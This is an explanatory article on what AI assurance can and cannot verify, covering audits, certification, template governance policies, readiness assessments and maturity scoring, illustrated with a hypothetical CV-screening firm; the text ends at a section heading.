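# AI assurance: what third-party audits, readiness assessments and governance documentation can verify

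## What assurance is and which claims it can support

Assurance is a conclusion, based on evidence and stated criteria, that is meant to justify confidence in a claim. AI assurance concerns claims about artificial intelligence systems and the companies that make or use them, such as the claim that a medical chatbot meets an accuracy target or that a bank reviews every model before staff start using it. Companies buy assurance, and things that resemble it, when they commission audits, apply for certificates, fill in readiness questionnaires or pay consultants to write AI policies. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted 524 firms selling such goods and services in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). Most of what they sell is either advice, training and help with procedures, or technical tools for assessing AI systems.

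When DSIT's researchers asked members of the public how they judge whether to trust a technology, participants mentioned familiar brands, word of mouth, and certificates or quality marks. But a certificate based on months of testing can look the same as one based on an afternoon spent reading a policy, so a certificate's value depends on what the assessor examined and what the resulting statement claims.

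### Where the term comes from

The term "assurance" comes from accounting. Investors cannot go through a company's books themselves, so an outside accountant examines the financial statements against agreed rules and signs an opinion. Accountants later offered the same service for other subjects, including sustainability reports and compliance with the law. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board wrote ISAE 3000, the rules for that wider work. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is one national edition.

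Engineers in safety-critical industries developed a parallel practice, the safety case, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier AI Auditing* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Aircraft makers produce this evidence while they build, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, whereas AI companies typically assemble theirs after deployment, once somebody questions their compliance. The paper proposes that every governance document should state from the start which evidence would show compliance and how much would be enough.

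British officials brought the term "assurance" from accounting into AI policy. In a 2021 blog post, *The need for effective AI assurance*, the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (later the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit) argued that regulators, executives and frontline users often lack the information or expertise to judge AI systems for themselves. By 2026 the idea had spread to industry proposals and American legislation. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the US advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes a range of approaches: audits of particular uses of AI, private organisations that certify models, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside assessors who work inside AI companies.

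### The parts of an assurance engagement

A firm might sell employers a tool for screening CVs. Instead of training its own model, the firm sends each CV and job advertisement to another company's general-purpose model, with a prompt the firm has written, and turns the answer into a recommendation on whether to call the applicant back. The firm tells customers that the tool is fair.

CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) took from accounting the five elements that an assurance engagement on such a claim would need: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The three parties are the one responsible for the subject matter (here the CV-screening firm), the assessor, and the people who will rely on the result (here the employers). As Brown (2026) notes in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, ISAE 3000 adds two more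 roles: measuring the subject matter against the criteria, and commissioning the work. The CV-screening firm could fill both. Rejected applicants, who can be harmed by a bad tool, may have no role at all. When many people might read a report, ISAE 3000 lets the assessor limit its intended users to major stakeholders with significant and common interests.

Criteria are the most difficult part of assurance for AI. As Brown notes, nobody can audit the sentence "the system is fair", but an assessor can audit a claim that selection rates for different groups stay within a defined tolerance under a named standard. The choice of criterion can decide the outcome. In an example from ISAE 3000, one evaluator might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Financial auditors work from established criteria, while AI auditors mostly develop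 their own for each engagement and then have to judge whether those are suitable. In audits of large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act, Brown found that audit firms could handle questions about procedure but largely lacked criteria for how the algorithms behaved. This admission carries some weight because Brown's company, BABL AI, sells AI audits and lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000 in that law.

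Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The assessor must then reach a conclusion, and much of what companies buy does not meet this requirement. Under ISAE 3000, neither consulting nor an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement is assurance. In the latter, the practitioner carries out checks agreed with the client and reports the factual findings without an overall opinion. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) states the rule more bluntly: "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

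An assurance conclusion can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states an opinion in positive form, for example that the firm's account of its tool is fair. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work and reports only whether anything came up that suggests a material misstatement. The assessor may rely on interviews with staff and test few controls or none. Under ISAE 3000, limited assurance must raise users' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount, but it can range from that minimum to just short of reasonable assurance, so readers need to check the summary of work performed. Even reasonable assurance is not absolute, because assessors test samples, use judgment and work with evidence that is more often persuasive than conclusive.

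### Who checks, and what the result is called

The international vocabulary for testing and certification is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which ISO/IEC, the joint standards bodies behind it, confirmed as current in 2025. It has three classes of assessor:

- A first party provides the thing under assessment, or is that thing. Self-assessment belongs here, and so does the work of an outside consultant whom the provider controls.
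- A second party has a user's interest. An employer that tries out the CV-screening tool before buying it is one.
- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

The definition of a third party does not mention payment, and the maker of a system often pays the third party who assesses it.

First-party evidence can be detailed and still call for caution. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a vendor compared its own candidate-matching model with several general-purpose language models and reported differences in accuracy and bias. The vendor chose the tests and had a commercial interest in the results. The results may still be correct, but an employer would want someone else to repeat the tests.

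The terms for the results of assurance overlap. An audit is the process of gathering information and evaluating it against requirements set beforehand. In accounting, an attestation is a practitioner's signed opinion on whether a company's statement about itself is fair. ISO and IEC use the word more broadly, for any formal statement that something meets its requirements, including one that a company makes about itself. Certification is a third party's decision that an organisation, process or product meets a published standard. Accreditation is a recognised body's confirmation that a certifier is competent and impartial. In Britain that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found several certificates of competence in AI assurance, but none from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

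Researchers do not all follow these definitions. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), an audit examines what a system produces, usually after deployment and to find fault, while assurance also covers how people built the system and aims to improve it. Accountants treat an audit as one kind of assurance. A report's label is therefore a poor guide to the work behind it, and readers can learn more from its scope, meaning the systems, sites, risks and period that the assessor covered.

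### Four kinds of claim

Claims about AI systems and their makers fall into four kinds. A document claim is that a policy, plan or record exists and has certain contents. A control claim is that people or software did what the documents prescribe over a stated period. A control is a specific measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a required approval before release. A test claim is that a system met a stated threshold on stated tests at a stated time. A safety claim is that a system will cause no more than an acceptable level of harm in actual use.

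| Claim | What the firm asserts | Evidence an assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Our policy requires a bias test before each release | The policy, its date and a record that management adopted it |
| Control | From January to June, staff ran that test before every release | A complete release log, test records for a sample of releases, interviews |
| Test | On 1 June, version 4 called back matched applicants from two groups at rates within two percentage points | The test set, the exact version and settings, the raw outputs, ideally a rerun |
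| Safety | In use, the tool will wrongly reject no more than an acceptable share of applicants | A stated limit on harm, data from real use, and an argument that ties controls and tests to that limit |

Documents are the easiest evidence to check but the least directly connected to the system. Most teams handle compliance through risk registers, slide decks and hand-written reports that have no connection to the code that trains the model, according to *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026). The paper presents software that generates evidence during training, tested on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system. Without such software, an assessor has to reconstruct what people did from logs and interviews, which takes time. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit that lasts a few weeks and relies on a company's own statements to miss gaps between documentation and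 practice. They think an auditor needs months, and access to decision records and staff in several departments, to find such gaps, and would find them only in the areas examined. A written policy is still useful because without one the assessor has no rule to compare conduct with.

Even if the controls work and staff run the bias test before every release, the tool may still be biased, because the policy may set no pass mark or the test may be weak. Brown notes that a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, and that an audit of its management system (the policies, roles and reviews through which it runs its AI work) will not catch the bias. Nor does a good outcome show that the process was good, since a careless firm can ship one good version. Kim and colleagues therefore examine process and outcome together. They call the two signals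 complementary but incomplete, and do not claim to show that good process causes good outcomes.

A test claim is more informative about the system, but it is also narrow because it is precise. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models with one fixed prompt, which told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a callback. It set the models to give the same answer every time and used 24,024 pairs of applications to look for racial differences and another 48,048 to look for gender differences. Anyone with the same data and models can check the result, but it holds only for that prompt and those settings. A vendor who uses one of the fourteen models with a different prompt, or asks for a score out of 100, has a different system and needs a new test.

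The test may also measure the wrong thing. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) treats validity, whether the tool picks the better-qualified candidate, separately from fairness, and builds pairs of CVs for which the right answer is known. A tool that tossed a coin for each applicant would call back both groups at the same rate on average and would pass many fairness tests, but it would be useless to the employer and unjust to the strongest applicants.

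The largest gap is between a test claim and a safety claim, and part of it is statistical. If an assessor runs 300 CVs through the tool and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a tool that screens 100,000 applicants a year would make about 1,000 serious errors a year. This estimate assumes that the test CVs resemble the real ones.

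The rest of the gap comes from changes and combinations that the test did not include. Brundage and colleagues use the term configuration drift for cases where a company keeps the same model but changes a prompt, a filter or the rules that route requests between models, so that the system in use is no longer the one that was tested. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still help to cause harm as part of software that chains many actions together. Conversely, a system's other controls can keep the risk low even when its model has worrying abilities, so a bad result for one component does not prove that the whole system is unsafe. The CV-screening firm also does not control the model underneath its product. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible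 only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

ISO and IEC make the same distinction by using "verification" for confirming that a claim about past events or results already obtained is true, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. Document, control and test claims all concern the past, so an assessor can in principle verify them. A safety claim concerns the future, so an assessor can at most find it plausible, and how plausible depends on the argument as well as the evidence.

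### How much a pass should change a buyer's mind

CDEI distinguish trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which a system either has or lacks. A pass is useful to a buyer to the extent that it brings the two closer together, and probability theory gives a way to work out how far it does. Call a vendor sound if its tool really has the property that the buyer cares about. Then:

odds that the vendor is sound after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

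Here P(pass | sound) is the share of sound vendors that pass, and P(pass | unsound) is the share of unsound vendors that pass. Suppose half of 200 vendors are sound, and 95% of the sound vendors pass an assessment. If 80% of the unsound vendors also pass, 95 of the 175 certified vendors are sound, so a certificate raises the buyer's confidence that a vendor is sound from 50% to about 54%. If only 10% of the unsound vendors pass, 95 of the 105 certified vendors are sound, and the buyer's confidence rises to about 90%. These rates and the other starting points in the table are illustrative.

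| Share of vendors who are sound | Confidence after a pass, if 80% of unsound vendors pass | Confidence after a pass, if 10% of unsound vendors pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 70% |
| 50% | 54% | 90% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% |

Sound vendors do equally well in both columns, so a buyer learns little from their high pass rate and more from how often bad vendors fail. One reason a bad vendor might pass is what accountants call detection risk, the chance that an assessor's procedures miss a material misstatement. ISAE 3000 treats such risks as a matter of professional judgment that nobody can measure precisely, so a buyer is unlikely to find the figure in an assurance report.

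A vendor can also weaken a strict assessment by trying several assessors and showing customers only the best result. If an unsound vendor has an independent 10% chance of passing with each of three assessors, its chance of obtaining at least one pass is about 27%. A pass then raises a buyer's confidence that the vendor is sound from 50% to about 79%, instead of 90%. Even a failure on the lenient assessment would cut confidence from 50% to 20%, but vendors have little reason to publish failures.

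A review's error rates depend on the question as much as on the assessor. A review of the CV-screening firm's policy may almost always be right about whether the policy exists. But if an employer wants to know whether the tool discriminates, the same review could easily pass four out of five vendors whose tools do, because a vendor with a biased tool can write the same policy as a vendor with a fair one.

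## Template policies, risk frameworks and implementation plans

Few companies write an AI policy from scratch. Consultants, law firms and software vendors sell packs of templates, and government agencies and trade associations give some away. The company fills in its name, its systems and its managers' titles, and may pay for help with the rest.

### What the buyer receives

A typical pack has six parts. The table shows what the CV-screening firm would have to add to each part and which records would suggest that staff use it.

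| Document | Contents | What the firm must add | Records that suggest real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use policy | Rules on which AI tools staff may use, and with what data | Approved tools, banned uses, penalties | Refused requests, approved exceptions |
| System inventory | Each AI system's owner, purpose, supplier and data | Every system, including AI features inside ordinary software | Entries that match invoices and user accounts |
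| Risk register | Possible harms, each with a score, an owner and a response | The scores and the reasons for them | Dated changes after tests, complaints or incidents |
| Impact-assessment form | Questions about whom a system could affect and how | Answers for each system | A project that managers changed or dropped because of the answers |
| Committee charter | Members, powers and meeting schedule | Names, and the power to stop a release | Minutes of decisions that went against a product team |
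| Phased plan | Tasks for, say, the first 30, 90 and 180 days | Deadlines, budget and staff | Finished work that an outsider can inspect |

The inventory matters most because it determines what the other documents cover. If support staff paste applicants' CVs into an unlisted chatbot, the risk register will have no entry for it and nobody will fill in an impact assessment.

Risk registers can look more precise than they are. Many templates have staff score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose a firm gives "tool wrongly rejects older applicants" a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 4, for a score of 8, and only scores above 10 go to the board. A manager who thought the likelihood was 3 would get 12, which would go to the board. Unless the template defines what each number means, the result depends on who fills in the form. This matters because senior managers are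 supposed to act on the scores. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats registers of technology risks as input to a profile of the risks facing the whole enterprise.

A firm can also complete much of a phased plan just by writing and approving documents. It meets the milestone "approve a bias-testing policy by day 30" when a manager signs the policy. The milestone "by day 90, the release software blocks any version without a passing test" takes engineering work, and an outsider can check it by trying to release an untested version.

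### From the NIST framework to a client's policy

Many packs sold in the United States follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency released in January 2023 after several public drafts and workshops. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* divides the work into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and risk tolerance across the organisation.
- Map covers what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
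- Measure covers testing and other ways of assessing the risks.
- Manage covers which risks to act on, what to do about them and how to monitor the results.

The functions break down into 72 subcategories, which a pack's author turns into documents. The Govern subcategory on keeping an inventory of AI systems becomes a spreadsheet. The Map subcategory on the likelihood and size of each impact becomes the impact-assessment form and the scores in the register. The Measure subcategory on evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results becomes a policy clause such as "every model is tested for bias before release".

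NIST intends its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) for voluntary use by organisations of any size and in any sector, so it sets no pass mark for bias and no acceptable level of risk. NIST also does not certify companies against it. A vendor that calls itself "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" is usually reporting its own judgment, and it can use the phrase whether it tolerates a gap between groups of two percentage points or twenty.

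The author fits the pack to a client by adding the client's own rules. *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (Data Science & Engineering Experts, 2026), a consultancy's guide for banks, insurers and investment firms, matches the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI to financial supervisors' existing concerns. For example, it matches fairness to testing for disparate impact under fair-lending rules. The guide concedes that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule, but presents it as a "common spine" that lets one programme answer all the regulators. Such a mapping shows that the topics overlap, but it can't show whether work done under one heading would satisfy a bank examiner, because that depends on the work itself.

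NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists version 1.0 as under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The consultancy's guide, last reviewed in October 2026, still builds on version 1.0. A revision would not change a client's duties under discrimination law, but a policy that justifies bias testing only by citing version 1.0 could lose its stated basis, so a careful author would cite the law as well.

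NIST has also started to write its own templates. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides forms for describing datasets and models to the public. NIST plans to submit this draft to the international standards process. It expects standardised documentation to give organisations a useful starting point, particularly those without the resources to build their own templates (American National Standards Institute, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation*, 2026).

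The draft leaves out complete AI systems because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature. The Center for Democracy and Technology objected that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. At the CV-screening firm, for example, the prompt, the cut-off for a callback and the screen that recruiters see all affect who gets an interview, and a form about the underlying model would cover none of them.

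### Checking one clause

Suppose the firm adopts the clause "every model is tested for bias before release". The clause would be hard to break because it defines none of its important words. The firm does not train models, so on a literal reading the clause might cover nothing the firm makes. A new prompt or an update by the model's supplier could change the callbacks without counting as a "release". "Bias" might include sex but not age. "Tested" sets no pass mark, so a version that fails badly still complies, and the clause does not specify who runs the test.

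A more useful clause would make somebody responsible and set a limit:

> Before any change to the model, prompt or cut-off reaches customers, the evaluation team runs the current bias test on that exact configuration. The head of product may release the change only if callback rates for the listed groups differ by no more than two percentage points. The chief executive must sign any exception.

The firm would still have to design the test. In 2026, NIST published a draft four-stage method for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

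Even the better clause supports only a document claim until someone compares it with records that could show it to be false. An assessor would need at least these:

- **A release log**, preferably one that the deployment software writes automatically. A change with no matching test breaks the rule.
- **Test results**, with the date, version, settings and raw outputs. A test of version 4 does not cover version 4.1, and a test run the day after release came too late.
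- **Dated approvals.** An approval that predates the test result suggests that the manager signed without looking at it. An approval of a failing version, with no signed exception, breaks the rule.

The number of records the assessor checks also matters. Suppose the firm made 40 releases in six months and skipped the test for four of them. An assessor who picks ten releases at random has a 30% chance of missing all four. With twenty releases the chance falls to about 5%, and a script that matches every release to a test would find them all. But a sample drawn from the log can't reveal a release that the log omits, so the assessor should also compare the log with another source, such as the hosting provider's deployment history.

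If records are missing, staff may have skipped the tests or run them without documenting them, so the assessor can confirm only that the policy contains the clause. When a template comes with sample evidence, an assessor can mistake a generic test record for proof that staff ran the test. Critics have accused the compliance company Delve of supplying customers with pre-filled evidence.

### What published documents leave out

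Most companies keep their internal policies private, so much of the evidence on AI documentation comes from what developers publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

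The final scores averaged 41. IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each. The 2024 average was 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. Stanford CRFM's project summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

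The individual indicators are more informative than the totals. All 13 companies published rules on what users may do with their models, but far fewer published evidence that their protections work:

| Subject | Companies that list what they considered or did | Companies that publish results | Companies that let outsiders reproduce the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
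| Mitigations (measures to reduce risks) | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies are more willing to publish test results on capabilities than on risks because capability results can help sell the model, whereas risk results could help someone sue. The pattern seems to have continued into 2026, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that frontier model developers rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. But Wan and colleagues' index measures disclosure, and a company may test its mitigations thoroughly and publish nothing. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into its report. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, against 25 for the other six, partly because they could reveal information that the researchers had no way to find.

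An older study covers many more developers in less depth. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, looked at model cards, the standard summary pages that accompany models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. In October 2022 the platform hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a card. That is 43%, slightly below the 44.2% in the paper's text, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

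| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections discussed results, or about 4% of all cards. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched text inserted by two automated model-building tools. Those sections may well be accurate, since the tools can track emissions during training, but they are little evidence of whether a developer thought about the subject. In a later sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% and material on interpretability, meaning how a model arrives at its outputs, in about 20%. Its sample and method were too different to show a trend.

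Liang and colleagues also tested whether better documentation increases a model's downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. In a batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while comparison models showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26, the cards had no clear effect, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that documentation can make a model more popular even when the model itself hasn't changed. Some of the new users may have had good reason to download a model, because they could now tell what it was for.

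### Why paper and practice separate

Sociologists described this gap long before companies had AI policies. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many offices, plans and procedures because outsiders see them as signs of a properly run organisation. They bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. When the procedures get in the way of the work, managers avoid close inspection and let the work depart from the procedures, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

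A company's policy can become decoupled from its practice without anyone lying. A CV-screening firm, for example, may need an AI policy because large employers ask for one before they sign a contract. Later, the product team postpones a bias test because it could delay a release that a customer is waiting for. The policy has already helped to win the contract, and the customer is unlikely to notice the missing test, because employers rarely learn about the good applicants that a tool rejected. Decoupling should be less common where customers can see bad results themselves, such as when a transcription tool garbles a meeting.

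Hiring an auditor does not necessarily close the gap between policy and practice. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power studied the spread of auditing through British public life and business. He argued that auditors increasingly checked an organisation's own control systems instead of the work itself, and that organisations reshaped themselves to be easy to audit. Sometimes a compliance department dealt with the audit and everyone else carried on as before. In other cases, staff put their effort into whatever they could document. Fitting documents to a checklist can also be harmless. For example, after the transparency index's researchers supplied model answers for each indicator, almost every disclosure from IBM followed their format.

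In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman noted that American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, policies and grievance procedures, some of which did little to change how managers treated people. For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined about a thousand federal court decisions and found that judges increasingly took the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether they worked. Employers had thus, in effect, helped to define compliance. AI law could develop in the same way. Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, a company that discovers a violation through its own internal review has a defence if it otherwise substantially complies with NIST's profile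 for generative AI or a similar framework. How hard that defence is to establish will depend on whether courts examine a company's practices as well as its documents.

These theories explain why a policy may have no effect, but some formal structures do change behaviour. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did least to increase the share of women and Black people in management. The broadest gains followed when employers made particular people responsible for diversity, through committees, dedicated staff and plans with goals. The study was observational and did not concern AI, but it suggests that a committee charter with named members and real powers does more than a statement of principles.

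Amironesei and Dunietz make a related case for documentation, writing that thorough records make decisions easier to trace and that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. This is plausible, but they offer it as guidance and report no experiment. They also acknowledge that superficial documentation may earn more trust than none, which benefits the provider but may harm the buyer.

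Documents can also create duties that others can enforce. If the CV-screening firm writes its bias-testing rule into a contract, an employer can sue when the firm ignores it. If the firm advertises the rule, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false statement as deception. An engineer under pressure to skip the test can point to the policy, and an assessor can compare the rule with the release log. The clause with the two-point limit is more useful for all these purposes than "every model is tested for bias before release", which the firm could hardly break. The vague version also carries less legal risk, which gives the firm's lawyers a reason to prefer it, so a customer who wants an enforceable promise will probably have to ask for a numerical limit.

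## Readiness assessments and maturity scores

Consultants sell two products under the name "AI readiness assessment". In an adoption assessment, the assessor checks whether an organisation has the data, skills and equipment to use AI. In a gap analysis, the assessor compares the organisation's practices with a published standard and lists what to fix before a formal audit. With clean data and good engineers, the CV-screening firm could do well in an adoption assessment but still do badly in a gap analysis because nobody there keeps a complete release log. A high adoption score may even come just before a rise in risk, since a company ready to use AI in more of its work will soon have more systems that can go wrong.

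### From questionnaire to action list

A thorough assessment of either kind has six steps. At the CV-screening firm, the part on bias testing might go like this:

1. The head of product fills in a questionnaire and ticks "yes, for all systems" next to bias testing.
2. In an interview, an engineer tells the assessor that the team skips the test when a release is urgent.
3. The assessor asks for the test reports from the last five releases and receives two.
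4. The assessor scores bias testing on a scale from 1 (no process) to 5 (software blocks any untested release), and gives it a 2.
5. The assessor combines this with the scores for other subjects into a maturity level, such as "developing" or "managed".
6. The firm receives a list of actions, such as making the release software require a test report.

Cheaper products leave out the interviews and the document review. On the questionnaire alone, the firm might have scored 5 for bias testing.

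The result also depends on who answers. *The use of maturity models in improving project management performance* (2014), which covered more than 90 people in seven organisations, found that individuals' ratings of project management maturity varied very widely. If the head of product gives bias testing a 5 and the engineer gives it a 2, reporting the average of 3.5 hides their disagreement, which is the most useful finding.

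Most of these scales derive from the Capability Maturity Model for software development. Thordsen and Bick's *A decade of digital maturity models* (2023) describes it as a blueprint for later models, which on average cover six subjects and have four to six levels.

### Four instruments compared

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, uses its *Readiness assessment methodology* to assess countries on five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological. Officials answer a questionnaire, workshops add views from companies and civil society, and a published report gives the results and policy recommendations, according to the Latin American site indicelatam.cl. The site counted about 50 countries working with the method, of which Chile was the first to finish. UNESCO and its partners consulted more than 600 stakeholders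 for India's report, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). Anyone can check some of the findings, such as the statement in the summary of the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) that the country has no finalised national AI strategy.

Britain's DSIT drafted a self-assessment questionnaire for companies, particularly small ones, in *AI Management Essentials* (2024). Its ten sections of multiple-choice questions drew on the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. DSIT wanted someone with broad knowledge of the company's governance to answer, and planned to turn the answers into a rating for each section and a list of actions. The tool covered a company's processes and explicitly did not evaluate its products. In the fairness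 section, for example, a company would report whether it had defined fairness and had ways to detect unfair outcomes, and how often it reviewed them, but not what it had found.

The technology company Cisco says its 2025 survey of AI adoption covers 8,000 senior leaders at organisations with more than 500 employees. Cisco's *AI Readiness Index Methodology* explains that respondents did not know who had commissioned the survey, and that Cisco does not know who took part. That removes one reason to exaggerate, but nobody checks the answers against records. Cisco scores each of 49 indicators at 100% for full deployment, 25–50% for partial deployment and 0% for none. It combines these into six weighted "pillars" (strategy, infrastructure, data, governance, talent and culture) and an overall score. It calls companies that score 86 or more "Pacesetters" and those that score 30 or below "Laggards".

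Certification bodies sell or give away gap analyses for ISO/IEC 42001. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025) is a checklist that companies fill in themselves. ISOQAR warns that answering "Yes" throughout does not guarantee certification. BSI, the British standards body, offers to carry out an assessment itself, which its *AI management system certification ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) describes as voluntary, advisory and informal. The client learns where it falls short and what evidence a later auditor will accept.

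| Instrument | Who answers | Who checks the answers | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's method | Government officials | Nobody formally, though workshops add outside views | A national report |
| DSIT's draft tool | The company's own managers | Nobody | Nothing |
| Cisco's index | Senior leaders, anonymously | Nobody | Results for groups of companies |
| BSI's pre-certification assessment | The client's staff | BSI's assessor | Nothing, unless the client publishes it |

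Only BSI's assessment puts an outsider in front of one company's actual practices, and it does not lead to a certificate by itself.

### What an average hides

Suppose an assessor gives the CV-screening firm 5 out of 5 for governance, 5 for policy, 4 for training, 1 for testing and 1 for monitoring. The average is 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2, a middling score, even though the firm barely tests its product. A firm with four 3s and a 4, which does everything tolerably well, would get the same average. The average is also a poor guide to what managers should do next, because raising training from 4 to 5 adds 0.2, the same as raising testing from 1 to 2, and a training course probably costs less than a test programme.

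Giving more weight to testing and monitoring is only a partial fix. If each counts *w* times as much as each of the other subjects, the score is (14 + 2*w*) ÷ (3 + 2*w*). With triple weight, the firm still scores 2.2, more than double its mark for testing.

Averaging is common in practice. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), a survey of companies, averaged each company's answers to produce its overall maturity score. The score for day-to-day measures covered only risks that the company had already identified as relevant, so a company that had never considered bias would lose no points for doing nothing about it. In Cisco's index, if all 49 indicators counted equally, a company could leave six entirely undone and still score 88, which would make it a Pacesetter.

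The opposite approach is to use the lowest score. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), a test of the NIST framework, did this for four linked components, such as assigning responsibility and connecting it to someone with authority. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) required organisations to meet every indicator for a level, on the grounds that the weakest part of governance limits the whole. In its simulations, about a fifth of the organisations using the paper's own framework reached level 2, and none of those using either of two simpler arrangements did. This is weak evidence about real hospitals, because the simpler arrangements lacked features that the indicators required.

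Under a minimum rule, the CV-screening firm would score 1. Raising testing to 4 would not change that score unless the firm also improved monitoring, so the rule can hide progress. A single mistaken rating can also determine the overall score.

Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, combine an average with minimum requirements. Their model places one released version of an AI agent, meaning software that takes actions by itself, on a level from 0 to 7. Assessors rate up to 40 capabilities from 0 to 3 and record separately how strong the evidence is, from documentation up to independent testing. A weighted score sets a provisional level, which gates can then reduce:

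final level = min(level earned by the score, limit set by the gates)

In the paper's worked example, an agent scores 51.25 out of 100, which is enough for level 4, but it gets level 2 because nobody has shown in actual runs that its safety features work.

When Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agents, using only code and documentation, 17 reached level 1 and one reached level 2. For the other 12, the language models used as judges did not receive the files they needed. When the judging was repeated, the level stayed the same in 27 of 30 cases with the same evidence, but in only 11 of 22 with a different selection of evidence. Naik and colleagues, who work at an AI company, set the thresholds by their own judgment and have not yet validated the levels. They advise against using a level as evidence of compliance, a certification or a prediction of incidents.

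Publishing the separate scores is a simpler way to keep an average from hiding weak areas. A customer who sees 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1 can spot the two low scores without a formula.

### Whether scores predict outcomes

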